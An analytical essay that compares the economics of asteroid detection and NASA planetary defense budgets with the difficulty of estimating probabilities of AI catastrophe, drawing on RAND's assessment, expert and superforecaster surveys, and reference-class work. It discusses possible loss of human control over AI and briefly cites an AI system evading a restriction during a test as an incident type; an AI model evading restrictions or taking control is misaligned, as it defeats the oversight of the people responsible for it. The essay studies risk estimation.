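The National Research Council committee described what the United States could do with three annual budgets, each five times the one before. It called these levels "somewhat arbitrary". The last two columns of the table compare the budgets with the 91 deaths a year that the committee expected from undiscovered asteroids.

| Annual budget | What it would pay for | How long | Budget divided by 91 deaths | Deaths it must prevent each year to be worth its cost, at $10 million per death |
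|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Existing surveys, radar observations and some research | Indefinitely | $110,000 | 1 |
| $50 million | The above, and a ground-based facility to finish the 140-metre search by 2030 | About 4 years | $550,000 | 5 |
| $250 million | The above, with telescopes both on the ground and in space, and a test of deflection on one asteroid | Under 10 years | $2.7 million | 25 |

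The lowest budget would provide $4 million to continue the ground-based surveys, $4 million for radar observations from Puerto Rico and California, and $2 million for research. Radar can determine an orbit precisely from a few observations, so it can end a false alarm quickly. The lowest budget would never complete the 140-metre search. The middle budget could complete it but would probably not allow the United States to launch a space telescope or test deflection without partners.

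The figures per death are lower bounds on the cost of preventing one, because they assume that the programme prevents all 91 deaths, which no programme could do. The smallest budget would leave most 140-metre objects undiscovered, and no survey can catalogue every long-period comet. If the largest programme prevented half the deaths, it would cost $5.5 million per death prevented.

If preventing a death is worth $10 million, even the largest budget is worthwhile as long as it prevents a little over a quarter of the expected deaths. For a government that counts only American deaths, about 4 of the 91, the three budgets cost at least $2.6 million, $13 million and $66 million per death prevented, so only the smallest could be worthwhile.

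These figures also compare a year's spending with a year's risk, which understates the value of the two larger budgets. The committee expected to need them for only a few years, but astronomers can often rule out an impact for the next century. If the largest budget ran for ten years and halved the expected deaths for a hundred, it would cost $2.5 billion and prevent about 4,550 deaths, at roughly $550,000 each. The annual figures are lower bounds on the cost per death only for a programme that has to continue for as long as its benefits do.

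### Spending as insurance

The National Research Council described work on asteroids as insurance, with premiums that go entirely towards preventing the loss. It left the country's political leaders to decide how much to spend.

The insurance comparison helps explain why a programme can be worth paying for even if no asteroid threatens anyone for centuries. People who insure a house don't consider the premium wasted if the house never burns down. They also pay more than their expected loss, because they want to avoid ruin. By the same reasoning, a government might pay more than $910 million a year, the value of 91 deaths at $10 million each, to remove the whole risk. All three budgets the committee considered are well below that amount.

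An asteroid programme is more like a smoke detector and a sprinkler than an insurance policy, because it is meant to prevent harm rather than pay for it afterwards. After a global catastrophe, there might be no functioning economy in which to spend an insurance payout. A survey is the detector, because it reveals a danger without removing it. At the $50 million level, the United States would have a good survey but no tested defence except evacuation.

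Insurers also set premiums from past claims and spread losses over many customers, but a global impact has no past claims and would affect everyone at once. Boslough (2019) adds that nobody can put objective figures on losses that are irreplaceable or that spread through famine, migration and war. Planetary defense specialists therefore use expected deaths per year as a substitute, which he considers flawed and confusing but relatively easy to estimate. The insurance argument is a good reason to spend something on asteroids, but it doesn't help in choosing between $10 million and $250 million.

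### The dispute over climate change

The Council's table of deaths from various causes led to a formal dissent. A draft had included 150,000 deaths a year from climate change, an estimate made for the World Health Organization. The steering committee removed the figure and explained in a note that it did not think a reliable estimate was available, "among other reasons". Boslough (2010) wrote in *Minority Opinion* that two of the other reasons were that the figure was irrelevant to asteroids and that a debate about climate change might distract readers from them.

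Mark Boslough, who sat on the panel that studied deflection, rejected both reasons. He thought it wrong to remove data to avoid a political argument, and he considered climate change more relevant than anything else in the table. About half of the 91 asteroid deaths come from impacts above the global catastrophe threshold, which would kill people mainly by changing the climate. Asteroids and climate change also threaten everyone regardless of how they live, unlike tobacco or shark attacks.

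Committee members gave their accounts in Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes*. Irwin Shapiro, who chaired the steering committee, did not recall any discussion of human-caused climate change. He was concerned that the table mixed figures based on actual statistics with others based on assumptions, some of them shaky. Michael A'Hearn, another panel member, said there were doubts about the predicted number of climate deaths and a separate worry about distraction. He would have preferred a shorter table, limited to distinct events with identifiable victims. He also doubted the air pollution figure, and possibly the one for tobacco.

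Boslough replied that the asteroid figure fails the same test. Most victims of a global impact would die of hunger, cold or violence, and nobody could identify them individually as impact deaths. The climate estimate was also closer to observation in one respect. Tony McMichael, the epidemiologist who produced it, said the 150,000 deaths were already occurring around 2000, from malaria, malnutrition, diarrhoeal disease and flooding. He used a model to attribute them to climate change, not to predict a catastrophe that had never happened.

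Boslough had the better argument on consistency. If climate change was to be left out because its figure depended on a model, asteroids had to be left out too, and then the table would have had no purpose. The committee could have printed both figures and explained how analysts had obtained each.

Some of his own comparisons were weaker. He put the chance of a global asteroid catastrophe this century at zero if it would take an object larger than 3 km, because astronomers had found all the near-Earth objects above that size. He acknowledged that this leaves out long-period comets. For a threshold of 1.5 km, he used Alan Harris's estimate that about 30 such objects remained to be found, and put the chance that one would hit Earth this century at 0.0005 percent. He compared this with a chance of more than 20 percent that the climate would warm by 4°C, and concluded that a climate catastrophe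 was 40,000 times more likely. That ratio depends on the assumptions that 4°C of warming would be a global catastrophe and that 1.5 km is the right threshold for asteroids. He also called the 91 deaths an upper bound because they rest on a low threshold. But the same figure includes a reduction in tsunami deaths that the Council thought might be unjustified, so the true average could be higher.

The disputed row would have put annual deaths from climate change at about 1,600 times those from asteroids. That ratio can't determine how to divide a budget between them, because the division depends on how many deaths an extra dollar prevents. Alan Harris, who produced the figure of 91, agreed with much of the dissent but regretted that it distracted from the report's main conclusions.

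### From $4 million to $300 million a year

When the Council reported in January 2010, the United States was spending about $4 million a year on the search and well under $1 million on studying deflection. Congress had set the 140-metre goal five years earlier, but the White House had since requested no money for it and Congress had appropriated none. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, published by the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, puts the cost of the search at about 0.02 percent of NASA's spending, less than the travel budget for staff at NASA headquarters.

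The White House first proposed a large increase in planetary defense spending in 2010, and by 2019 NASA was spending $150 million a year on it. The later figures below come from NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025). The US fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | All planetary defense | NEO Surveyor | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $296.7 million | $255.7 million | $41.0 million |
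| 2026 (requested) | $304.2 million | $266.3 million | $37.9 million |
| 2027 (projected) | $346.3 million | $305.5 million | $40.8 million |
| 2028 (projected) | $81.0 million | $37.1 million | $43.9 million |

The 2024 total is above the Council's highest level, although it is worth roughly $205 million in 2010 prices. Most of it pays for a single spacecraft, leaving about $40 million a year for ground surveys, orbit calculations and everything else. In May 2025, one full-time civil servant oversaw NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office with help from one contractor, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). One observatory told the auditors that two of its cameras were old and needed replacing.

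Irregular funding made NEO Surveyor more expensive. *ASD Funding for NEO Surveyor*, a paper from another advocacy group, the Alliance for Space Development, reports that Congress provided $142 million for fiscal 2022, but NASA did not let the project spend most of it. In November 2022, NASA adopted a new plan to fit the available money, which raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and moved the launch from 2026 to 2028. Some reports give a cost of $1.2 billion, which appears to cover development only. At $1.6 billion, the telescope would be worth its cost in the Palley team's decision model if a life is valued at about $6 million or more, up from the original $3 million. US agencies commonly use a higher value than that.

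The project has kept to the new plan and is aiming to launch in September 2027, ahead of the 2028 date. In October 2026, NASA reported that the sunshade, the spacecraft's largest component, was ready. NASA expects the telescope to take 10 to 12 years to meet the 140-metre goal, so it would finish in the late 2030s at the earliest, nearly twenty years after the original deadline.

Funding for fiscal 2027 was still uncertain in the spring of 2026. The Trump administration asked Congress to cut NASA's budget by 23 percent and its science budget by 46 percent (Dreier 2026, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*). The House Appropriations Committee rejected those cuts in a bill that keeps NASA's total at $24.4 billion and sets aside at least $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. The bill also includes $20 million for OSIRIS-APEX, a spacecraft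 intended to study Apophis around its close pass in 2029. The administration had proposed ending that mission a year earlier. The final appropriation may differ from the committee's bill.

NASA projects that its planetary defense budget will fall to between $74 million and $84 million a year from 2028 to 2030. Some decline is normal once a spacecraft has been built, and the Council had expected its largest budget to be needed for less than a decade. *Planetary Defense Coordination Office Proposed to Fight Asteroids* (David, 2010) reports that an advisory group to NASA made a similar proposal in October 2010, recommending $250 million to $300 million a year for ten years, then $50 million to $75 million a year. The group meant the lower budget to begin when the 140-metre search was largely complete and NASA had tested the main methods of deflection. But in the current projections the drop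 comes as the new search is starting, and the NASA Office of Inspector General found that NASA has no further discovery or deflection missions planned.

### Events, laws and budgets

New laws and studies have often followed soon after dramatic events, but large increases in funding usually have not. In July 1994, at least 21 pieces of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left scars visible from Earth for months. The House of Representatives asked NASA that year for a programme to find 1 km objects, and the survey began four years later with a few million dollars a year. Congress set the 140-metre goal a year after the alarm over Apophis in December 2004, but the budget stayed at about $4 million.

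The Planetary Society's *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years* concludes from this history that outside events drive policy but funding depends on events inside NASA. On this account, budgets grew mostly when NASA asked for more money, which it did when asteroid work served a larger programme.

The first two increases fit this explanation. In early 2010, the White House cancelled NASA's plan to return astronauts to the Moon and began to consider asteroids as a destination. NASA's budget request that year raised funding for the asteroid search to about $20 million and described the asteroids it would find as possible places for astronauts to visit. In April 2013, two months after the Chelyabinsk explosion, NASA asked to double the search budget to $40 million. It tied this increase to a plan to find a small asteroid and move it into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to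 explore. Federal budgets also take many months to prepare. The explosion may have made the request easier to defend, but the timing alone is not enough to show that it caused the increase.

DART, the 2022 deflection test, had local support as well. Congress began adding money for it in 2017 without a request from NASA. The Maryland laboratory that built it had no other planetary mission lined up, and it sought support from both Congress and NASA. NEO Surveyor lacked such support for years. It lost several competitions for science missions because judges compared it with proposals designed purely for research, and it moved forward only after NASA gave planetary defense its own budget.

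The alert over 2024 YR4 is a more recent case. Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder* reported that members of a House committee discussed the asteroid and NEO Surveyor at a hearing in the spring of 2025. The administration's request for fiscal 2026 set planetary defense 2.5 percent above its 2024 level, while planetary science as a whole fell by 32 percent. The alert may have helped to protect the programme, but the entire increase was for NEO Surveyor, which was already at an expensive stage of construction under the 2022 plan. The request for everything else in planetary defense was 8 percent lower than in 2024.

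The Planetary Society's explanation is based on only a few spending increases, which often had several possible causes. The Society also campaigns for this spending. Laws that brought no money at first may still have mattered later. NASA justifies NEO Surveyor as the fastest way to meet the goal Congress set in 2005, and the mission would be harder to justify without that goal.

### What the analyses contributed

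Risk calculations have most clearly influenced what NASA looks for. A NASA team chose the 140-metre limit in a 2003 study because finding objects of that size would remove much of the risk left after the search for 1 km asteroids. Congress wrote the limit into law two years later, long before anyone paid for the telescope needed to meet the target.

Expert reports also affected NASA's organization and its choice of projects. The 2010 advisory group recommended a planetary defense office with a separate budget, and NASA set up the office in 2016. In 2019, a National Academies study endorsed the telescope that became NEO Surveyor. *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* credits that study and the support of NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, with ending the deadlock over the telescope's funding, at least for a time. This is good evidence that an analysis helped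 to release money, although the study endorsed a particular telescope and needed a powerful supporter inside the agency.

The 2010 report is less likely to have caused the first increase. It appeared only weeks before the White House published its budget request, which was probably too late to affect the request. The Council's interim report of August 2009 had already warned that the 140-metre search had no new funding, so it could have had some influence. But NASA gave human spaceflight as the reason for the increase.

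Public support does not appear to follow the calculated risk closely either. In *Popular Impact*, Melamed, Rao and colleagues (2023) asked people in the United States and Britain to divide an imaginary disaster budget. Respondents gave planetary defense about 10.5 percent on average. Those who overestimated the danger were more likely to favour additional spending, while those with an accurate idea of the probability were less supportive at first. Yet respondents assigned somewhat more money by the end of the survey, after learning more about the subject. Most also felt an obligation to protect other countries, including rivals, which is at odds with counting only American deaths. Respondents were not spending their own money, so their answers are a poor guide to how much tax people would pay.

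Spending has risen as expected deaths have fallen. The Council estimated more than 1,000 expected deaths a year before the search for 1 km asteroids, when the United States was spending about $4 million, or at most $4,000 per expected death. By fiscal 2024 it was spending $297 million against 91 expected deaths a year by the 2010 estimate, or about 180 by NASA's 2017 estimate, which works out to between $1.6 million and $3.3 million per expected death. Higher spending per death can make sense, because the remaining asteroids are smaller and harder to find, and a space telescope costs far more than time on existing telescopes. But a government that based its budget on expected deaths would have spent much more in the 1990s, when the risk was larger and cheaper to reduce.

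## What estimates of AI catastrophe lack

In 2022, Congress ordered an assessment of six threats to civilization over the next 30 years, including asteroids and artificial intelligence. RAND, a US research organization, carried it out for the Department of Homeland Security. Its report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers the same points for each threat.

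| | Asteroids and comets | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 30 m: every 100 years or so; 300 m: every 100,000; 3 km: every 10 million | "Deeply uncertain", and dependent on human decisions |
| Consequences | Deaths estimated for each size of object | Greater danger from war, disease and climate change, unstable institutions, possible loss of human control; no death toll |
| Evidence | Geological record, telescope observations, the DART test | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
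| Next ten years | Constant or falling risk | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |
| Response and recovery | Evacuation and other preparations | "Not applicable", because the outcomes are too uncertain |

Readers can check the asteroid figures for mistakes. For example, the interval of 100 years for a 30-metre object looks too short, since NASA's 2017 counts imply roughly 450 years. The AI column contains no numbers to check in this way.

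Willis and colleagues deliberately left out probability estimates because they would have had little confidence in any estimate for something so new, even one from a structured survey of experts. They also thought that ranking six very different threats by a single number would hide too much. They call a risk "deeply uncertain" when analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main causes interact, how likely each outcome is, or how to value the outcomes. On timing, they found no compelling evidence that AI could take control from humans within 30 years. But a lack of evidence does not make an event unlikely, as the RAND team notes elsewhere in the report.

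Astronomers can count near-Earth asteroids and calculate the chance of collision for each orbit. Analysts can count AI models, companies or computer chips, but they do not know what share of them is dangerous, and the systems that cause the most concern do not exist yet. Undiscovered asteroids, by contrast, already exist and probably resemble the catalogued ones. The near-Earth population has also stayed roughly steady for billions of years, whereas analysts would need to revise any estimate of the chance of catastrophe per AI system with each new generation.

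### Where a probability can come from

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can support a probability with past cases, a theory, or personal judgment. They argue that only judgment is available for extinction caused by AI.

The frequency of an event in past cases can serve as its probability in a new case if the cases are similar enough. Such a set of past cases is called a reference class, and choosing one always involves some judgment. A car insurer might get an answer 20 percent higher or lower by using different accident records, which is good enough for setting a premium. Choosing a class is harder for political events. No country had left the euro by 2015, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested that a Greek exit could count as a failed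 negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have proposed using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

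A theory can replace past cases if it describes the system well enough. Narayanan and Kapoor treat asteroids as an exception among extinction risks because an impact is purely physical. Astronomers estimate the risk of large impacts mainly by counting large asteroids, rather than by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, as Narayanan and Kapoor describe. This correction strengthens their argument, since AI has no such count either.

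Some researchers have tried to build a theory for part of the AI problem by estimating how much computing power a human-level system would need. They assume that it would perform about as many operations as a brain, and then assume how many a brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions much shakier than the ones about asteroids. Even a correct estimate would only help predict when such a system might exist, not whether people could control it.

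Some critics of AI catastrophe estimates object to their use in public policy, though not in principle to putting a probability on a unique event. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and a forecaster's number is not a reason. This is a good argument against treating the published probabilities as authoritative, but it does not show that the danger is small, because when evidence is missing, the risk could as easily be high as low.

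### Evidence that leaves people where they started

People who disagree about an asteroid soon stop disagreeing. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief,

> new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the new evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose one person gives an asteroid a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth and another gives it 1 percent. A new measurement is 10,000 times more likely if the asteroid will miss. The first person's estimate drops to 0.01 percent and the second's to 0.0001 percent, so the initial disagreement no longer matters.

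*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an online essay, argues that evidence about AI need not bring different starting estimates closer together. The essay calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific approaches arrive at about the same value from the available evidence. Its example is a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects very capable AI to kill everyone. Bostrom has compared building such AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die anyway without it. Yudkowsky replied with a parable in which people welcome an incoming asteroid because they hope it will make them immortal. Another year without a catastrophe fits both views equally well, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the evidence barely changes anyone's estimate, whether they started at 50 percent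 or 1 percent.

Some evidence could widen disagreement about the risk. Suppose a new AI model finds many unknown security flaws in software. One observer concludes that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to control them and raises the estimate of catastrophe, while another lowers it because they expect the discovery to frighten governments into regulating AI.

The essay's claim that a thousand years of safe AI would never settle the matter holds only for views that predict safety throughout that period. Ten years without a catastrophe would count against the view that there is a 10 percent chance of one each year, since that view gives the outcome only a 35 percent chance. Views that differ about what will happen before a catastrophe can also be tested against each other. Views are hardest to test when they predict no warning signs until AI passes some level of ability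 that nobody can specify in advance.

The essay also raises a problem of definition. Writers on extinction often include the "permanent loss of humanity's potential", but no finite period of observation can show that a loss is permanent, because people might recover later. Two analysts who each define the phrase in measurable terms will probably estimate the chances of different events. Surveys can avoid this by asking about a number of deaths within a fixed period.

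### Borrowed frequencies

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* is the most systematic attempt to find reference classes for AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) He collected cases that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble and worked out how often each kind had ended in extinction or serious failure.

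| Reference class | What it measures | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Known extinction threats, including asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
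| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |

One analysis put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how its inputs were combined. That range spans a factor of about 1,700. Estimates of how often a 140-metre asteroid hits Earth have differed by a factor of fifty since 1941, and by about nine since 2018.

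The row for inventions shows how much depends on the analyst. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff used a standard formula that gives a small positive probability even when an event has never occurred:

> estimated chance = 0.5 ÷ (number of inventions + 1)

The lowest figure, 0.61 percent, comes from counting about 81 separate inventions, and the highest comes from counting about seven broad categories of invention. Both cover the same history, so the tenfold difference comes from the grouping. The fact that no invention has caused extinction is also weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to count the inventions if one had.

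Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other's comparison with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that listing them shows which one a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. Someone who starts from what humans did to other large animals will worry much more than someone who starts from supernovas. Listing the classes helps locate a disagreement, but it does not produce a frequency. Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough and recommends adjusting its results by intuition.

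### What experts and forecasters say

In a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38 percent of the respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI outperforms humans at every task.

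Estimates also vary with who is asked. At a public event at Harvard on AI and extinction, the audience gave a mean of 50.5 percent to a slightly different version of Grace's question before the discussion began. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and AI had advanced in the two years since the earlier survey. An older study, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), found a similar effect among specialists. On average, people at a conference on AGI gave a 24 percent chance of existential catastrophe once AI reaches human level, compared with 8 percent among highly cited AI researchers and 6 percent among members of a Greek AI association. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known individuals that range from below 0.01 percent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman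 Yampolskiy.

Group medians have been steadier over time. Willis and colleagues cite surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 percent in 2016, 2 percent in 2019 and 5 percent in 2022. AI changed enormously in those years, but perhaps researchers saw no evidence about how dangerous it is, as the argument about non-convergence would suggest. Or 5 percent may be what people write when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out.

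The latest figures come from a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute, a US group that studies prediction, surveys regularly. The panel had 339 members when the institute announced it in November 2025, a few months after the first survey. The institute also puts its questions to superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an event, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. Panel members answered between May 19 and June 10, 2026, for a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

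| Median expert estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the experts gave a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause by 2100, and the median expert attributed two thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30 percent.

These estimates can be put directly into the asteroid formula, but the main input is then a median of opinions. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so a 1 percent chance by 2050 means at least 8 million expected deaths, or around 330,000 a year, compared with the National Research Council's figure of 91 a year for asteroids. The AI figure would fall to 91 only if the probability by 2050 were about 1 in 360,000. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people without much quantitative training tend to lump such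 small probabilities together, so survey respondents may not distinguish well between 1 in 100 and 1 in 360,000.

### Whether forecasters have earned trust

Good forecasters might deserve trust even when they cannot fully explain their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the most ambitious test of this idea, a tournament held from June to October 2022. It brought together superforecasters and specialists in various threats, and offered them money for accuracy and for persuading others. The organizers hoped that discussion would produce agreement, but *The Extinction Tournament*, a newsletter article, reports that it mostly did not.

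| Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

A quarter of the AI experts therefore gave an estimate at least 100 times as high as those of the lowest quarter of superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly the same speculation that other people offer, with no quantitative models of how things would go wrong. If they had to choose, they would give more weight to the superforecasters' numbers, because training in forecasting has been more useful than subject knowledge in other fields, but they think even those numbers could be far too high.

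Researchers can score the short-term predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute released its first accuracy results from the tournament in September 2025, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes forecasts of how long a task AI systems will soon be able to complete. These scores show who understands the pace of progress, but they are weak evidence of who is right about extinction, which depends on what very capable systems would do and whether people could stop them.

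Longer-range predictions about AI have a poor or thin record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a finding that forecasters tend to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked, although the data are limited. It also warns that a question's wording can substantially change the answer. The people who write the surveys can also misread the results. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report from the expert panel after readers noticed a mistake in how it presented one question, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

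Narayanan and Kapoor add a mathematical objection, that a forecaster could exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without losing any reputation. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who is just as good but never gives any event less than 1 percent. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and those differences barely affect their scores. It would take around a hundred million predictions under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be confident that the first forecaster is better.

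This result depends on mixing rare events with common ones. A researcher who looked only at a forecaster's 1 percent predictions would need far fewer predictions. If 300 unrelated events each really have a 1 percent chance, there is about a 5 percent chance that none of them happens, so 300 predictions without a single event would already suggest that the forecaster's estimates were too high. Researchers could therefore detect the mistake in principle, at least in forecasters who make hundreds of predictions about rare events. But someone who judges rare floods or coups well may not judge AI well, and this is the stronger part of the two authors' case.

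They also suspect that the estimates are too high for social reasons, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They acknowledge that there are also reasons for underestimation, but leave those aside because they think the burden of proof lies on anyone who wants to restrict AI. That may be a fair rule for a political debate, but using it to estimate the risk means counting errors in only one direction.

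### Incidents as a substitute for fireballs

Small asteroids explode in the atmosphere often enough for scientists to count them, and specialists use these explosions to illustrate the danger from larger asteroids. The planetary scientist Terik Daly introduced the subject with a map of fireballs at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022). AI systems also cause small harms, and a growing list of incidents from 2025 and 2026 might seem to offer the same kind of evidence.

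To get from small events to large ones, an analyst needs a law that connects them. A common candidate is a power law:

> frequency of events with at least D deaths = frequency of events with at least 50 deaths × (D ÷ 50)^(−a)

The exponent a determines how quickly events become rarer as they become deadlier. The expert panel gave a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. At a steady rate, that is one event about every 25 years. If each such event is treated as killing at least 50 people, the law gives these results for a catastrophe that kills 800 million:

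| Exponent a | Average interval (years) | Chance by the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1,600 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 100,000 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 400 million | 0.000006% |

A modest change in the exponent can change the estimate from a serious risk to almost none. For asteroids, the corresponding exponent relates frequency to energy and is about 0.8. Astronomers can check it by counting objects at sizes between a fireball and a 10 km asteroid, but there are no AI disasters of intermediate size to count. The panel's estimates of 1 and 5 percent by 2050 would require exponents below 0.3, so the experts probably think of a global catastrophe as a different kind of event from today's accidents, with different causes.

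AI incidents are harder to count than fireballs. Satellites record explosions in the atmosphere whether or not anyone reports them, but many AI incidents become public only if a company, a victim or a journalist discloses them. An increase in reports could come from more accidents, more use of AI or better reporting. AI's role in an incident is also often unclear. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, more than double the 2022 figure, but that total includes crimes with and without AI. Freitas-Groff tried to extrapolate from serious AI incidents to human extinction, using several statistical distributions, and called the result a "tenuous and poor fit".

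AI incidents are better evidence of how failures happen than of how often they happen. If a system evades a restriction during a test, engineers can examine how it did so. A single well-documented case can show that this kind of failure is possible, but it doesn't establish a rate for catastrophes.

### A danger that reacts

Unlike asteroids, AI companies and governments can change course after a forecast is published. On June 12, 2026, days after the expert panel finished its survey, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic. In the survey, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some panel members also expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

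A forecast of AI catastrophe therefore includes a forecast of how people will respond to warnings, possibly including the forecast itself. If a high estimate persuades governments to act and nothing happens, it may be impossible to tell whether the estimate was wrong or the action worked. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a related point. Analysts can calculate the asteroid risk without deflection and then subtract the effect of deflection, but this approach fails for AI, because without human activity there would be no AI. Nor is there an obvious level of "no precautions" to start from, since companies work on making their products controllable for ordinary commercial reasons. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here, which seems too strong. A forecaster can specify which policies an estimate assumes, much as the panel's two scenarios specify the pace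 of progress, although the estimate then applies only to those policies.

The last factor in the asteroid calculation is the share of deaths that a precaution prevents. DART measured what one spacecraft did to one asteroid, so engineers have at least a starting point for estimating that share. For AI, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026) found that the effectiveness of legal and policy measures was still uncertain, and they asked 24 US experts which looked most promising. Even the direction of the effect is disputed. RAND lists a pause in AI development among the ways to reduce the risk, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting development would probably increase it. Another reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk.

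Precautions against AI could also mean losing or delaying its benefits, whereas deflecting an asteroid deprives nobody of anything useful. Willis and colleagues therefore recommend weighing the harm from AI against its benefits, including help with other catastrophes. Estimating those benefits would require separate forecasts.

### The modelled part of the asteroid estimate

The contrast with AI risk is sharpest for the frequency of impacts. It is much weaker for the number of deaths, which depends heavily on how large an asteroid must be to cause a global catastrophe, a threshold no one has measured. Narayanan and Kapoor write that scientists can estimate it from nuclear test data and some physical assumptions, but the estimates range from about 1 to 3 km.

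The argument about non-convergence also applies to asteroid impacts. Scientists can't learn from a century without a large impact whether a 2 km asteroid would starve a billion people. Someone who puts the threshold at 1.5 km and someone who puts it at 3 km can study the same telescope data for decades and still disagree. The essay treats the chance of an extinction-level impact as canonical, which is reasonable for the chance that an object of a given size hits Earth but doubtful for the chance that the impact causes extinction. RAND's team reports low confidence in how any of its six threats would lead to the collapse of civilization. The benefit of deflection is also partly guesswork, since Newberry's 1-in-20 figure was a placeholder.

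Astronomers can reduce the risk without settling how many people an impact would kill. Once they have ruled out an impact by a particular 2 km asteroid, they don't need to know whether the size threshold for a global catastrophe is 1.5 km or 3 km to dismiss that asteroid. AI researchers have no equivalent way to rule out a catastrophe from a particular system. A model that passes today's safety tests may behave differently when people use it for something new, and the result is even weaker evidence about the more capable model that replaces it.

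## Whether action should wait for a probability

There is no data on how often AI causes a catastrophe, so the probabilities that researchers publish are mostly judgments. Some people think governments should not restrict AI based on such numbers, while others think that waiting for better ones could be the worst mistake of all.

### The case for demanding a number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor illustrate the problem with an invented forecast in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. If they announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land on Earth within ten years, sensible people would ask for the evidence before acting. Governments have to rank threats, and they give alien invasion a low priority. If they did not screen threats in some way, anyone could claim public money for an imagined disaster.

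They think a government owes people reasons because it can compel them. Someone who offers odds on a horse race owes nobody an explanation, because people can ignore the odds. But companies cannot ignore a government that forbids them to release AI models for anyone to download and modify, and they would lose money because of a forecast they cannot examine. Large stakes make this worse, because a 1 percent chance of billions of deaths would justify almost any expense, including a halt to AI development, so a mistake in the probability can lead to an enormous mistake in policy.

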